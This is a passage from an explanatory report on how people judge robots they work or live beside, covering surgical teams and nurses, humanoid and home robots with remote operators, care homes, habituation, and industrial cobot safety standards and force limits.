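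High acceptability ratings can come from mistaken beliefs, so a test should also check perceptual alignment, meaning whether people's beliefs about the robot's abilities are accurate. Otherwise a robot could pass because participants wrongly thought it was too soft to hurt them.

Finally, evaluators who set a pass mark have to specify whether it applies to first encounters or long-term use. Most passengers will meet an airport robot once, so their first reaction matters more than an average over ten encounters. The cleaners who work beside it will meet it every day, so their opinion after months of use, when the novelty has gone and they know how often it gets stuck, is more informative than their first impression.

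## Robots in the operating theatre

Surgeons steer the arms of the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, by remote control, and the robot makes no decisions itself. They used it in about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). A cart the size of a large refrigerator stands at the operating table, and its four arms reach into the patient through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console, usually against a wall, and looks into a viewer at a magnified picture from a camera inside the body.

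Several other people work near the robot's arms. A scrub nurse passes instruments, a first assistant stands at the patient's side, and a circulating nurse fetches supplies from outside the sterile area. The anaesthetist sits near the patient's head. They all have to work around movements that the surgeon controls from across the room. The patient neither uses nor operates the robot, so they count as a bystander, though an unusual one, because the whole task is for their benefit. They can judge the robot only before the anaesthetic and after waking up.

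### A surgeon with their back to the team

In open surgery, the team huddles around the table, often close enough to touch. In *Sensing (Co)operations*, Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) describe how this changes with a da Vinci surgical robot. They spent 14 months at two American teaching hospitals and watched 31 operations, 16 of them robotic. During the robotic part, the surgeon sat with their back to the team and their eyes on the viewer, and sometimes couldn't look away without risk to the patient.

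The distance also changes how people talk. Pelikan (2018), in *What's going on there?*, analysed 68 hours of recordings of surgeons asking colleagues to do things. In open surgery, the surgeon usually asked and the colleague did it. In robotic surgery, the colleague usually said aloud that they would do it before doing it. If nobody answered, or the job took unexpectedly long and nobody explained why, the surgeon couldn't tell what was happening and the team had to talk to sort it out. The spoken reply is roughly like a robot's legible motion, since it lets the surgeon know early what a colleague is about to do.

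More talk also creates more chances for misunderstanding. *Effects of Experience and Workplace Culture in Human-Robot Team Interaction* (Cunningham, Chellali and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of gallbladder operations in which changing an instrument took more steps and more speech with a robot. It also cites an experiment in which simulated surgeon–nurse teams worked faster with scripted or automated messages than when they spoke freely. The automated messages led to the most errors, apparently because the technology was unfamiliar. A review, *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2023), names the surgeon's separation from the patient and team as the main contributor to interruptions.

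The first assistant does much of the work of bridging this gap. One told Cheatle and colleagues that he kept one eye on the robot and one on the screen, and listened for changes in the pitch of the anaesthetist's monitors. In another operation, the surgeon's picture was blurred but the screens around the room looked sharp, so the team didn't see the problem until he sent his own picture to those screens.

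The screens let everyone follow the operation without giving everyone a say in it. In one case, the first assistant and scrub nurse warned a surgeon that his instrument was getting close to the bladder. He dismissed the warning and carried on, and the observers couldn't tell whether he had changed course. In an interview, the surgeon recalled another disagreement and admitted that his colleague might have been right. A team that cooperates in a robotic operation may therefore be deferring to the surgeon, so its cooperation is weak evidence that its members find the robot's movements acceptable.

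### What nurses report

Schouten, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of operating room technology on intra-operative nurses' workload and job satisfaction*, asked gynaecology nurses at a Dutch university hospital to compare open surgery, robotic surgery and keyhole surgery (a category that also included other minimally invasive operations). Nineteen nurses completed a standard workload questionnaire for surgical staff. The average workload scores were 32.60 for open, 30.32 for keyhole and 40.82 for robotic surgery. All three are below 50, the level above which earlier researchers considered workload potentially harmful, but the robotic score is 35% higher than the keyhole score.

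The table shows the individual ratings that differed significantly. Each rating is the sum of three scores out of 20, for preparation, the operation and the period after it, so the maximum is 60.

| Rating | Open | Keyhole | Robotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 18.95 | 16.00 | 22.58 |
| Time pressure | 20.26 | 19.68 | 25.37 |
| Distractions | 16.16 | 16.84 | 23.05 |
| Job satisfaction | 46.47 | 34.53 | 31.95 |

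Nurses complained about long preparation, equipment faults, dim lighting and crowding. They also felt less involved, and one said that "because you don't have much to do you just sit down". But video showed that nurses were slightly more active during the main part of robotic operations than during that part of the other kinds of operation. Schouten and colleagues suggest that the nurses' tasks may have been less engaging rather than fewer. The comparison is weak because they had recordings of only six robotic and four open operations.

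The robot may not be the only reason for the lower satisfaction. Open operations at the hospital tended to involve sicker patients, and nurses welcomed the greater challenge. The nurses also had less practice with robotic surgery. The researchers added the satisfaction question to the questionnaire themselves, and they call its results exploratory.

*Adaptation of a novice robotic nurse team to the Medtronic Hugo RAS* (2026) followed nurses who were new to the Hugo, another surgeon-controlled robot, through 20 hernia repairs. After each operation, the nurses filled in the same workload questionnaire and one based on the technology acceptance model. The median workload was 27 for scrub nurses and 14.5 for circulating nurses. The middle half of the scrub nurses' scores ran from 14 to 47, and one nurse exceeded the recommended level. The team's learning curve had not levelled off by the end,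 so some of the workload may ease with practice. The study had no comparison group doing the same repairs by hand, so it can't show how much of the workload came from the robot.

*The ergonomic impact of robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery on operating room nurses* (2026) reports more favourable views from a survey of 56 scrub nurses in 12 hospitals. The robotic theatre was comfortable for 69.6% of them and uncomfortable for 12.5%. Their workload was lower with the robot than in keyhole surgery according to 56.4%, and higher according to 27.3%. Most (78.6%) rated the team's communication and coordination as very good, so extra spoken confirmation doesn't seem to bother many nurses.

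Pain was still common, particularly in the neck (67.9%) and back (58.9%). Shoulder pain affected 14 of the 20 nurses with more than five years of robotic experience, but only 12 of the 36 with less. The researchers suspect that strain builds up over the years. But the nurses also worked on keyhole surgery, and the longer-serving ones were probably older, so robotic surgery may not be the cause. Only about one in seven had received ergonomic training.

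The Dutch nurses found robotic surgery more demanding than keyhole surgery, while most nurses in the larger survey found it less demanding. This may be partly because the larger survey concentrated on posture and physical strain, while the clearest differences in the Dutch study were in mental demand, time pressure and distraction. The 12 hospitals also had busy, established robotic programmes. Both results could be right, because a robot can be easier on a nurse's back and still make the work more stressful and less interesting.

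### Robots that hand over instruments

A robotic scrub nurse has to work out what the surgeon needs and when to offer it. For *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one from a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, and tested it in a simulated theatre. The robot's software keeps one list of what the surgeon seems to be doing and a separate list of the robot's own tasks. The robot can fetch gauze just because it predicts that the surgeon will soon want some. But if a handover depends on the surgeon having finished a step, the robot has to wait for evidence of that from its cameras or the surgeon's voice.

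The robot also slows down near a protected area around the surgeon. If d is its distance from the edge of that area and v_nom is the speed it would otherwise use, the speed command is

$$v_{\text{cmd}}=\begin{cases}\alpha(d)\,v_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } d>0\\ 0 & \text{if } d\le 0\end{cases}$$

The factor α(d) is close to 1 when the robot is far away and shrinks as it approaches. During a handover, the arm has to come within the surgeon's reach, so a separate monitor moves the arm back if it gets unexpectedly close. A third system stops the robot if it detects abnormal force or movement.

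The robot handed over the correct object in 14 of 15 single-object trials and completed 6 of 7 longer tasks. When the surgeon changed the order of a request, it succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, while a system following a fixed script failed every time. In five tests outside the cameras' view, the robot responded protectively every time with the third system on, but only twice with it off. The camera-based monitor was slow for use near people, taking an average of 4.8 seconds to respond to a hazard.

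All of these results concern task success or physical safety. Jia and colleagues did not measure whether the surgeon felt comfortable or could tell what the robot was about to do. This matters especially when the robot waits for evidence. A human nurse would normally say something, but a surgeon who sees the robot standing still can't easily tell whether it is waiting for a signal, has misheard or has broken down. The surgeons in Pelikan's recordings had similar difficulty when a colleague went quiet.

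*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous assistants, found four studies that named communication between surgeon and robot as a challenge. Spoken commands are difficult in a noisy theatre, and they leave out the gestures and glances that surgeons use without thinking. Outside surgery, the pilot work for *Help or Hindrance* (2025) tested how a robotic supply cart should give reminders and point out supplies to people practising a medical procedure. Combinations of speech, lights and sounds worked better than any one of them alone. A similar experiment with a robotic scrub nurse could measure how soon a surgeon knows which instrument is coming and whether the signals distract everyone else.

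### Humanoid assistants

In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) asked a surgeon about working with a robot. A G1 humanoid strapped to a chair held the camera while the surgeon removed tissue from a sinus in a human cadaver. A researcher wearing a headset controlled the robot's arm. The picture stayed stable and the surgeon completed the procedure, but the robot sometimes pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue, and it took up the middle of the narrow passage, where the surgeon needed room for instruments.

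In a half-hour interview, the surgeon asked for a robot that never moved erratically, gave warning before a fault and could withdraw safely from the patient. The surgeon also said that the team first had to agree on a common language and give directions relative to the patient. Practice made coordination much easier. For a future autonomous assistant, the surgeon wanted constant small adjustments with few spoken commands. Legible motion would then be more important, because the surgeon would have fewer words to rely on.

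The interview covers trust, safety and communication, so it goes further than a test of task success. But it records one person's opinion, and that person was coordinating with a human operator who understood the request and chose the movements. The study included no nurse, anaesthetist or living patient.

In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) went on to operate on living animals, with a surgeon controlling a G1 to remove the gallbladders of two pigs. The team completed both operations with the robot, except that the surgeons clipped a duct and an artery by hand. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second, which involved some minor bleeding and spilled bile. The team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

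Four surgeons and trainees filled in a survey afterwards, each about their own part. The two bedside assistants rated the ergonomics 3 out of 5 on average. All four rated the system's overall readiness for clinical use, averaging 2.5. They complained about overheating, interruptions and having to stay unusually vigilant. Several surgeons who worked on the experiments also co-wrote the paper, so some respondents may have been rating their own project. The survey did not measure legibility.

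Liang and colleagues suggest that a compact humanoid could ease crowding and keep sightlines open, which would address two complaints about the da Vinci. They haven't tested this with a full surgical team, and their surgeon wore a headset showing the inside of the patient, so the robot didn't restore eye contact. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes a less ambitious role, in which humanoids move equipment, help position patients and prepare the room but do not operate. Nurses would then be most affected, but neither humanoid study included them.

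### Surgery with less human control

Researchers are also training robots to carry out parts of an operation themselves. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a robot policy for keyhole appendix removal. The policy was learned from recordings of how surgeons moved hand-held instruments, then run in a living body. The paper focuses on task performance, specifically whether such recordings can produce a working policy.

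*SurgVIL* (2026), which uses surgical videos to help train robots, shows how much a success rate can depend on the test. In a needle task, the best policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a practice pad, 14 of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder, and 9 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood. Another policy also succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the pad but failed every trial on the pig tissue. These results count successful trials, so they don't show whether an assistant could have foreseen a failure and stopped the robot. That would be worth measuring even if the policy rarely failed, because the staff would have to intervene on the patient's behalf.

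### What a patient can agree to

Researchers can ask a patient who is awake how a robot makes them feel. *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (2025) does this for ultrasound scans, examining whether a virtual character and immersive images affect people's stress, trust and comfort. A patient under general anaesthesia can't answer, and the pulse on the monitor isn't evidence of what they think of the robot. Cheatle and colleagues saw a nurse rest a bundle of video cable on a sleeping patient's thighs to make the patient's legs less likely to get tangled in it. The precaution was sensible, but an awake patient could have asked her to put the cable somewhere else.

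Before the operation, a patient can agree to whatever the surgeon can describe, including the use of the robot, the alternatives, whether a trainee will control the arms for part of the time, and when the team will stop using the robot. Liang and colleagues set such stopping conditions for the pigs: unstable circulation, too little room or visibility to continue safely, or a technical limit that prevented safe completion. A surgeon could go through a similar list with a human patient.

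Patients can also decide who may watch. Schouten and colleagues filmed an operation only if the patient had signed a form at least 24 hours earlier and everyone on the team had agreed, and they blurred the patient's whole body. Cheatle and colleagues found that during ordinary robotic surgery, anyone who entered the theatre could see inside the patient's body on the screens. At hospitals that subscribed to live support, the da Vinci also sent an activity log to the manufacturer, whose engineers could change some settings remotely. A patient who learned about this only afterwards could reasonably object, even if the operation had gone well.

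No consent form can cover every decision made during an operation, because surgeons find things they didn't expect. Patients accept this partly because they trust the surgeon's judgement. If a learned policy controlled the robot, they would need to know how it had performed on living tissue like theirs, since a good record on a practice pad may be very weak evidence of that. They would also need to know who could stop the robot, and whether that person could follow its movements well enough to do so in time.

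After surgery, patients can judge their pain, scars and recovery, but they can't know whether a robot arm pressed on them or nearly cut the wrong tissue unless someone tells them. Patient satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the robot behaved acceptably during the operation. The staff can judge this better, provided they can see what the robot is doing and the surgeon listens when they object.

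## Robots in homes and care

A home robot is present day and night, unlike a surgical robot, which is used among trained staff for a few hours at a time. Often one person decides to buy the home robot, but the decision also affects that person's partner, children, guests and visiting carers, as well as any neighbours who can hear the robot through the wall.

Live Science's *'I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did'* takes its title from a reader who would happily let a humanoid do the housework. Of the more than 600 readers who had voted in the site's poll by mid-September 2026, 42% wanted a humanoid to take over their chores, and 36% didn't trust one with their dishes or data. Readers chose whether to vote, so the figures may not reflect wider opinion.

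Surveys of individuals can't show how often people who live together disagree. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot*, an early 2025 survey of American adults, found that 43% of men and 33% of women were interested. If the man and woman in a couple formed their views independently, both would be interested in 14% of couples (0.43 × 0.33), and only one partner would be in 48%. Real couples probably agree more often, but many could still disagree.

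Survey answers also depend on the question. In Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), 65% of American consumers expressed interest in owning a home robot. But Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* found that only 11% of American adults were likely to buy an assistant like Tesla's Optimus, and 73% were unlikely to. All these questions are about respondents as possible owners, but someone who would never buy a robot may still live with one.

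### Humanoids with a human operator

Few humanoids anywhere do useful work yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that the number working is in the low thousands. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO to households. Mielnik (2026) reported in July that it would reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Customers can buy it for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak describe marketing in which NEO vacuums, serves tea, wipes windows and carries laundry.

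NEO won't be fully autonomous at first, so human operators will control it. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas judged in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that the robot still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

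Households can also hire a humanoid by the hour. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a San Francisco woman who tried a $30-an-hour robot housekeeper from Tau Robotics. She thought it did a solid job, but a person was controlling it remotely, so her verdict reflects the operator's skill as much as the robot's.

Viewers of makers' videos can't easily tell how much of the work a person is doing. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers of humanoid robots. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had partial labels, five gave no indication, and the site couldn't check the last. None disclosed when a person was steering. A buyer therefore has to ask the maker how often an operator will see through the robot's cameras, and a guest has to ask the buyer.

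A human operator wearing a headset can make a robot both better at its task and less welcome in the home. The operator may notice that a glass is about to slip when the software would not, but also sees the letters on the kitchen table and whoever walks in. The buyer agreed to this, but a child's visiting friend did not. If task correctness means clean dishes, the operator can only improve the result, so a test of correctness would miss this objection.

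Guests need to know who is watching, and legible motion doesn't show them, because a robot can move in exactly the same way under software control as under human control. A guest who rates the robot 4 out of 5 for comfort might lower that to 2 after learning that a stranger could see the room, so evaluators should ask guests what they believe about the cameras before relying on their ratings.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) suggests several protections that would also suit an ordinary household. Robots and sensors should visibly indicate what they are recording and who can access it, blur the picture when nobody needs the detail, and store summaries instead of raw data. For example, an operator has to see a glass clearly to pick it up with the robot, but doesn't necessarily need to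 see the faces behind it. A warning light would help guests who know what it means, but someone who has just walked out of the bathroom would see it too late to avoid being recorded.

### Choosing a robot and giving it a task

Radka and colleagues showed people computer-generated pictures of older adults getting help with eight tasks, either from a humanoid or from a robot designed for that task, such as a stairlift or robot vacuum cleaner. In their first study, 40 people chose which kind of robot they would prefer at home.

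| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Climbing stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall preference | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

This format can hide objections, because someone who would refuse to live with a humanoid can choose the other robot. In the second study, 36 people could mark each robot as unacceptable. Between 16.7% and 55.6% rejected the humanoid, depending on the task. A third rejected the special-purpose robot for cooking, and fewer than 20% rejected it for each of the other tasks.

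People also gave reasons unrelated to the chores, describing special-purpose robots as "less intrusive" and "more discreet", and humanoids as "bulky". A housemate who never used the robot could have the same complaints. One statement in the second study, "I would feel comfortable having this robot around others", nearly covers bystanders, but the person answering is still the possible owner. Another is about comfort with having the robot in "my or my loved one's home", although someone might welcome a robot in their mother's house but not in their own.

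People who have a robot at home must decide what to let it do. Many new robots run on foundation models, which let them attempt a wide range of tasks on request, including ones they have never tried. Developers mostly report how often the robot succeeds. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what else people without robotics training want to know.

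They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and asked the rest to judge whether they would want a robot arm to do each of 16 tasks in their home, such as closing an oven door or moving a salt shaker onto a plate. Before each task, participants could see up to four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
- its estimate of how it would most likely fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
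- how it had failed at that similar task

Each of the four items was either present or absent, and every participant saw all 16 combinations once. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, with the odds set by its real success rate on that task. The average success rate was about 66%.

Every item made people feel better informed. Success rates did so more than descriptions of failures, but people also valued the failure descriptions highly. They trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher. Sheidlower and colleagues also recommend telling users how fast a robot works and how well it can work with people. In their second study, 14 people met an autonomous robot in person.

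People have good reason to want to hear about failures, because a success rate doesn't describe them. If a robot puts a vase on a shelf successfully 80% of the time, the other 20% could mean that it stops halfway or that it drops the vase. The rate may also be very uncertain. In one example from the study, a robot had succeeded at a similar task in 4 of 5 attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%.

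The robots' "estimates" were unusually accurate because the researchers presented real test results as predictions. A robot attempting something new at home would have to make its own estimate, which could be badly wrong. Even an accurate warning reaches only the person who asks for the task, so a parent in the next room may not know that the robot is about to lift a vase over a toddler's head.

### Care homes

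Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare private homes with residential care homes. In a private home, help usually comes from relatives or visiting carers, often with long gaps between visits, and nobody on site may know how to reset a robot. Care homes have staff, written procedures and audits, but their shared corridors are full of walkers, wheelchairs and hoists. Staff also have to keep evacuation routes clear, which limits where a large robot can wait.

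Care robots are usually meant to help older residents, but staff often handle the robots' alerts and data. A resident can therefore be a bystander to a machine bought for their benefit, much like a patient in surgery. Some residents with dementia can't explain what is bothering them, and staff may mistake an objection for a symptom.

The people around the robot also want different things from it. Clinicians may ask for detailed monitoring data when residents would prefer that the system record very little. Staff may welcome automation that saves them time, but families may worry that it will reduce human contact. Staff can therefore rate a robot highly even when residents and families have these concerns.

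Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms per day, recovery time after faults, staff workload and long-term reliability. If a system in a home with 40 residents raises one false alarm per resident every two days, staff have to answer 20 a day, which takes an hour at three minutes each. The review warns that staff may switch off a system that burdens them, even if it works well. Residents who dislike the system may not be able to switch it off.

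Evaluators can still learn something from residents who can't answer questions by recording whether they pull away, turn their heads or refuse to enter a room when the robot is there. Evaluators would need to make the same observations when a person gives the help, since some residents resist being washed or lifted by anyone. Relatives can help interpret the behaviour, but their own wish for more human contact may influence what they see.

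Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile online about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Each caregiver judged all four kinds of robot, in random order. The survey combined questions from an established acceptance model with questions about whether using the robot would be fair and moral, and caregivers also explained their views in their own words.

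Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive about robots, particularly for logistics and physically demanding work, but less keen on them for tasks that involve a lot of personal interaction. They hoped for lighter workloads, lower risk and more independence for patients, but worried about unreliable robots, a lack of human oversight and lost jobs. Many of these concerns were common to all three countries, though people interpreted and ranked them differently.

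The wider public seems more doubtful about care. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* describes a survey that the automation company Hexagon commissioned in late 2025, covering 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. When asked to choose between a human and a robot, 68% of adults chose the robot for heavy lifting and 54% for carrying and delivering, but respondents consistently resisted robots in care roles. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) also reports low trust in robots for work that needs empathy.

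The caregivers and the public may disagree less than it appears. Getting a patient into bed is both heavy lifting and care, so people's answers may depend on which description a survey uses. Caregivers and patients would also experience the robot differently, because it could spare a caregiver's back but would be lifting the patient. Neither survey can replace asking patients during or after a lift.

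### After the novelty wears off

People often react strongly to a new robot simply because it is new. Researchers call this the novelty effect. It can raise or lower ratings, since a walking machine may delight one person and alarm another. Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. A housemate who jumps whenever the robot comes round the corner will probably jump less after a month. People's opinions can also change without habituation, because they have learned something, such as how often the robot gets stuck.

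Brief encounters with robots tend to make people enthusiastic about them. The RAI Institute let visitors to its Robot Lab drive Spot, the four-legged robot from the posture experiment. Of about 10,000 visitors, a tenth drove it and agreed to be surveyed. According to *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (2026), the experience led people to see robots as appropriate in more places, and ideas about play and companionship emerged afterwards. By contrast, having met Spot before did not make Hashimoto and colleagues' participants feel safer. The results may differ because the visitors controlled the robot, or because they recorded their feelings straight after driving it, when the novelty would have been strongest.

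Universität Potsdam's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?* (2026) summarizes an article that Kühne, Zhou and Fischer published in *Science Robotics* in November. They argue that people's acceptance of humanoids depends heavily on the experience of interacting with them, including voice, touch, movement and social behaviour, and not only on performance or safety. People tend to respond best to a moderately humanlike robot, because a very humanlike one raises expectations that it may not meet. Repeated encounters change people's expectations and trust.

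If they are right, a rating from the first day should predict later use rather poorly, because most of the interaction is still to come. But their article is a theoretical analysis and didn't test this in homes. The other studies can't settle it either, since Radka and colleagues' participants judged pictures, the caregivers answered a single survey and the visitors drove Spot once. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite field studies in which everyday details, such as clutter and noise, led people to use robots differently than laboratory work had suggested. Those field studies give a reason to distrust early laboratory ratings, but they don't show how well a household's own first impression predicts its use of a robot six months later.

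A study that followed households would have to keep track of those that stopped using the robot. Suppose ten buyers rate a robot in the first week, with six giving it 4 out of 5 and four giving it 2. The average is 3.2. If the four unhappy buyers return their robots, the average among the rest is 4.0, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who surveyed only current owners might conclude that people had grown to like the robot.

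Use is also an imperfect measure of opinion. A person who can't dress without the robot will keep using it even if they dislike it. Their housemate may stop complaining because they no longer notice the robot, or because they avoid the kitchen while it is there. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask the housemate and record where they spend their time.

### One robot, two housemates

Suppose Nadia, who has very little use of her arms, shares a flat with Tom. Her humanoid robot helps her eat, dress and fetch things, and a remote operator takes over when it gets stuck. She rates it 5 out of 5 and he rates it 2, so the average of 3.5 doesn't represent either person's view.

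Nadia's rating is the best evidence of whether the robot meets the need it is there for, but an evaluator should ask what she is comparing it with. If the alternative is waiting four hours for a carer, a 5 may mean only that the robot is better than waiting. She may also be less able than Tom to get away from the robot. PC Gamer's *'It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it'* quotes this worry about humanoids in its title.

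Nadia should therefore rate the feeding robot's usefulness, its safety and her control over it separately. She could find the robot indispensable and still want to decide when the spoon moves. Radka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with motor limitations did not necessarily want a feeding robot to be fully autonomous and preferred to control parts of the process themselves.

Tom's rating reveals little about how well the robot helps Nadia. If its task is to help her eat, it can do that correctly whatever he thinks. His 2 is evidence of what it costs to live alongside the robot, but the number doesn't identify the cause, which could be its noise, its size, the way it comes down the hallway or the operator. The evaluator could change one thing at a time and ask both of them again. The results might look like this:

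| Arrangement | Nadia's rating | Tom's rating |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 5 | 2 |
| Slower in the hallway | 5 | 2 |
| No operator access in shared rooms | 4 | 4 |

In this example, Tom objects mainly to the operator. Nadia's rating falls by a point because the robot now gives up on some kitchen jobs. Tom's rating might have risen because he was getting used to the robot, so the evaluator should bring back the original arrangement for a while. If his rating drops to 2 again, familiarity probably doesn't explain the improvement.

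The household could then look for an arrangement that gets better ratings than a 4 from each person. The operator could ask permission before looking into a shared room, or a small feeding arm fixed to the table could handle meals without a camera that follows people around. If no option raises Tom's rating without making Nadia wait for help, the ratings can't determine which of them should compromise.

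## Robots in factories and warehouses

In a factory or warehouse, the employer chooses the robot and decides who works beside it. How those workers felt about the robot mattered less when fences kept them away from moving arms. But the thesis *Human-Aware Motion Planning for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* points out that a fence also prevents people and robots from sharing most tasks. Workers also tend to find ways around guards that block their access, which DGUV (2019), the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, counts in favour of robots that work without fences.

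Without a fence, the robot may touch someone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set conditions for such contact. Robots meant for this kind of work are called collaborative robots, or cobots. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, asking a safety conference that year whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. Engineers therefore have to assess the tool and the task as well as the arm's force.

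### Keeping away or touching gently

Engineers have two main ways to protect a worker near an unfenced robot. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot slows or stops before they can reach it. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them.

A robot that relies on separation needs enough room to stop in time. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

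$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards them. The robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to brake, covering a distance d_s while braking, and C is a margin for things like sensor error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus the margin. At half the speed, with equally hard braking, it drops to 0.49 metres. The robot can therefore keep working very close to someone by slowing down. But the formula doesn't account for how the person feels about a robot half a metre away, which is almost inside Hall's intimate zone.

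Force limits depend on the kind of contact and the part of the body. People can tolerate much more force when a robot bumps an arm, which can move away, than when it traps a hand against a table. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 places on the body. In one set of thresholds from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the pressure threshold is 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple and 210 at the base of the neck. DGUV also recommends monitoring the robot's position to keep it away from the head and neck, and its speed so that it can stop in time when it detects too much force.

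According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard. The contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. Some of the pressure limits come from a study of 100 people but strictly apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. Other limits came from a literature survey, and researchers at Fraunhofer IFF point out that nobody had verified them on human subjects. The researchers have since calculated replacements from tests on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressure-measuring device for pinching.

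DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* defines the pain threshold as the point where a feeling of pressure becomes a feeling of pain, so the threshold is subjective. Engineers are therefore already willing to base a safety limit on what people feel, at least when they can convert it into newtons. But the limit applies to one contact at a time. Painless knocks that would be trivial once a week would make the job miserable if they came every few minutes, even if each one stayed within the limit.

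### What the standards require

ISO 10218 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025) is ISO's main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool and the layout. The separation calculation is binding, but the contact limits for each body region are in an annex that is for information only.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, which is due to become a separate standard later. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists new cybersecurity requirements among the other main changes.

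| Document | What it covers | Status in 2026 | Closest provision on comfort, legibility or mental strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | In force since 2025 | Status indicators and warning devices |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between workers and cobots | Now part of ISO 10218 | Contact must stay below the onset of pain |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots outside industry and medicine | Final draft awaiting approval in June | Draft clauses on "Mental stress" and "Awareness of robots by humans" |
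| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids | Committee draft in June | None in its stated scope, which is safety hazards |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery in general | Applies from January 2027 | Manufacturers must minimize discomfort and psychological stress |

Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause on comfort, legibility or mental strain. Part 2 also leaves out noise. The standard excludes installations that the public can enter, such as a shop where customers walk past a robot arm.

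ISO's planned replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 comes closer. The draft (ISO, 2024) treats mental stress and people's awareness of robots as safety matters, although being aware of a robot doesn't necessarily mean knowing what it will do next. Its scope is still mainly human safety, and it excludes cleaning robots that have their own standards and driverless warehouse trucks, which ISO 3691-4 covers.

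The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further than the industrial standards. Manufacturers must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress "to the minimum possible". They should avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, and avoid monitoring tasks that demand long concentration. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand, which is close to a legal requirement for legibility. A separate clause on moving parts covers psychological stress among people who share a space with a machine but don't work with it.

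The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, from the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies (FEES). The regulation sets no numerical limit for stress, so an inspector would still need a way to measure it and a pass mark. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex relating the standard to the regulation's requirements, which could eventually help with service robots.

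### Standards for humanoids

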